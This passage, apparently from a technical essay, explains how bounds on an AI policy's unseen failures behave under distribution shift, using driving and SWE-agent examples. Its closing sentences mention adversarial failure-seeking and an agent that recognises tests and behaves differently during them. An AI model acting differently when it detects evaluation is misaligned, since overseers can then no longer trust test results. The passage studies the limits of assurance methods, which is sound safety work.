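Even with a fixed ρ, the bound limits only the average disagreement. If a regime accounts for 1% of ρ, complete disagreement throughout it adds just 0.02, so the policy could be wrong every time the regime occurs and still satisfy a bound that looks strict.

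### What a shift does to the numbers

Suppose no event is more than *C* times as likely in use as it was in sampling. "Something not seen in the recordings" is an event, so its probability grows by at most a factor of *C*. After 693 clean traces, the rule of three gave a limit of 0.43%. With *C* = 50, the limit in use is 21.6%. Lowering it to 0.43% would take 50 times as many clean traces, or about 34,650.

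The limit is reached only if everything unseen becomes 50 times as likely. This could happen because the conditions that were rare in sampling are also the most likely to produce unseen behaviour. If roads with worn paint make up 0.1% of the logged driving and 5% of real driving, and "hold" occurs only on such roads, its probability grows fiftyfold. By contrast, more driving on well-painted roads at night might not change the missing mass.

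If use includes events that had zero probability in sampling, no value of *C* exists. Suppose every logged drive took place on a dry road and 1% of real driving is on ice. Any *C* times zero is zero, which is less than 1%, so the argument gives no limit. The guarantee of Kazemi and colleagues does not need a *C*, because it holds in every box however often the system goes there. But ice would invalidate it too, because the car would respond differently from the one they sampled.

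Events that look new at one level of detail may be familiar at another. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) illustrate this in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with the children's game "hot and cold". An agent searches an infinite grid for a goal and is told only whether its last move took it closer. It starts within three steps of the goal in training and much further away in testing. The starting positions do not overlap, so no *C* exists for positions. But the agent needs only its recent moves and the replies to them, which can be the same at any distance.

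Their bound on the loss of performance in testing separates several sources of error. One is that the agent may visit abstract states that it rarely or never visited in training. Another is that a familiar abstract state may lead to different results in testing, which no amount of training can correct. To put a figure on unvisited states, they assume that the frequencies of the *k* abstract states are random, and drawn separately for training and testing. After *T* training steps, the expected share of testing spent in states that training never visited is

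(*k* − 1) / (*T* + *k* − 1)

With 1,000 steps, this is 0.7% for eight states and 50% for 1,000 states. A small abstraction therefore has fewer gaps of this kind, but it also merges more situations that need different actions. In the game, agents that remembered only one or two steps did significantly worse than agents that remembered four. The formula also depends on the shift being random, so it would be too optimistic if use tended towards the states that training had missed.

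### Where a value for *C* could come from

*C* cannot be estimated from the recorded traces, because they contain no information about use. Guessing it from individual steps is risky, because the ratios multiply along a trace. If each step of an 87-step SWE-agent run could be up to 1.1 times as likely in use as in the recordings, the whole run could be about 4,000 times as likely. For *C* to be at most 50, the factor for each step would have to stay below about 1.046.

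The calculation is much easier when only the mix of conditions changes and the system behaves the same way within each condition. The factors for the individual steps then cancel, and *C* is the largest ratio between a condition's share of use and its share of the sample. Engineers can control that ratio by choosing the sample. If they record equally many drives on each of five types of road, each type makes up 20% of the sample. No type can exceed 100% of real driving, so *C* is at most 5 whatever the mix. This is probably the most defensible source of a bound on *C*, because it requires no forecast of how people will use the system. However, the list of road types must be complete, and roads of the same type must not differ in important ways, such as worn paint on some country roads.

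If such a list has too many conditions to sample each one equally, engineers can measure how common each condition is in use, for instance from road surveys. They can also restrict the system to the listed conditions, so that the lane-keeping function does not switch on elsewhere. Both methods depend on sensors or surveys that can identify the conditions.

A different limit is available when the surroundings stay the same and only the policy changes, as in a software update. Abel proves that if two policies' action probabilities differ by a total of at most Δ in every state, then their distributions over visited states differ by a total of at most

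γΔ / (1 − γ)

where γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The probability of any set of states can rise by at most half this total. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.001, that is about five percentage points, so a missing mass of 0.43% could rise to about 5.4%. Because the limit is added instead of multiplied, it holds even if the new policy reaches states that the old one never did. But with Δ = 0.02 the possible rise is already 99 points. The condition must also hold in every state, including those that nobody has recorded.

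None of these sources works against an opponent who looks for failures, as KataGo's adversary did, because a ratio measured on ordinary players does not apply to such an opponent. Sampling conditions equally also would not help with an agent that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
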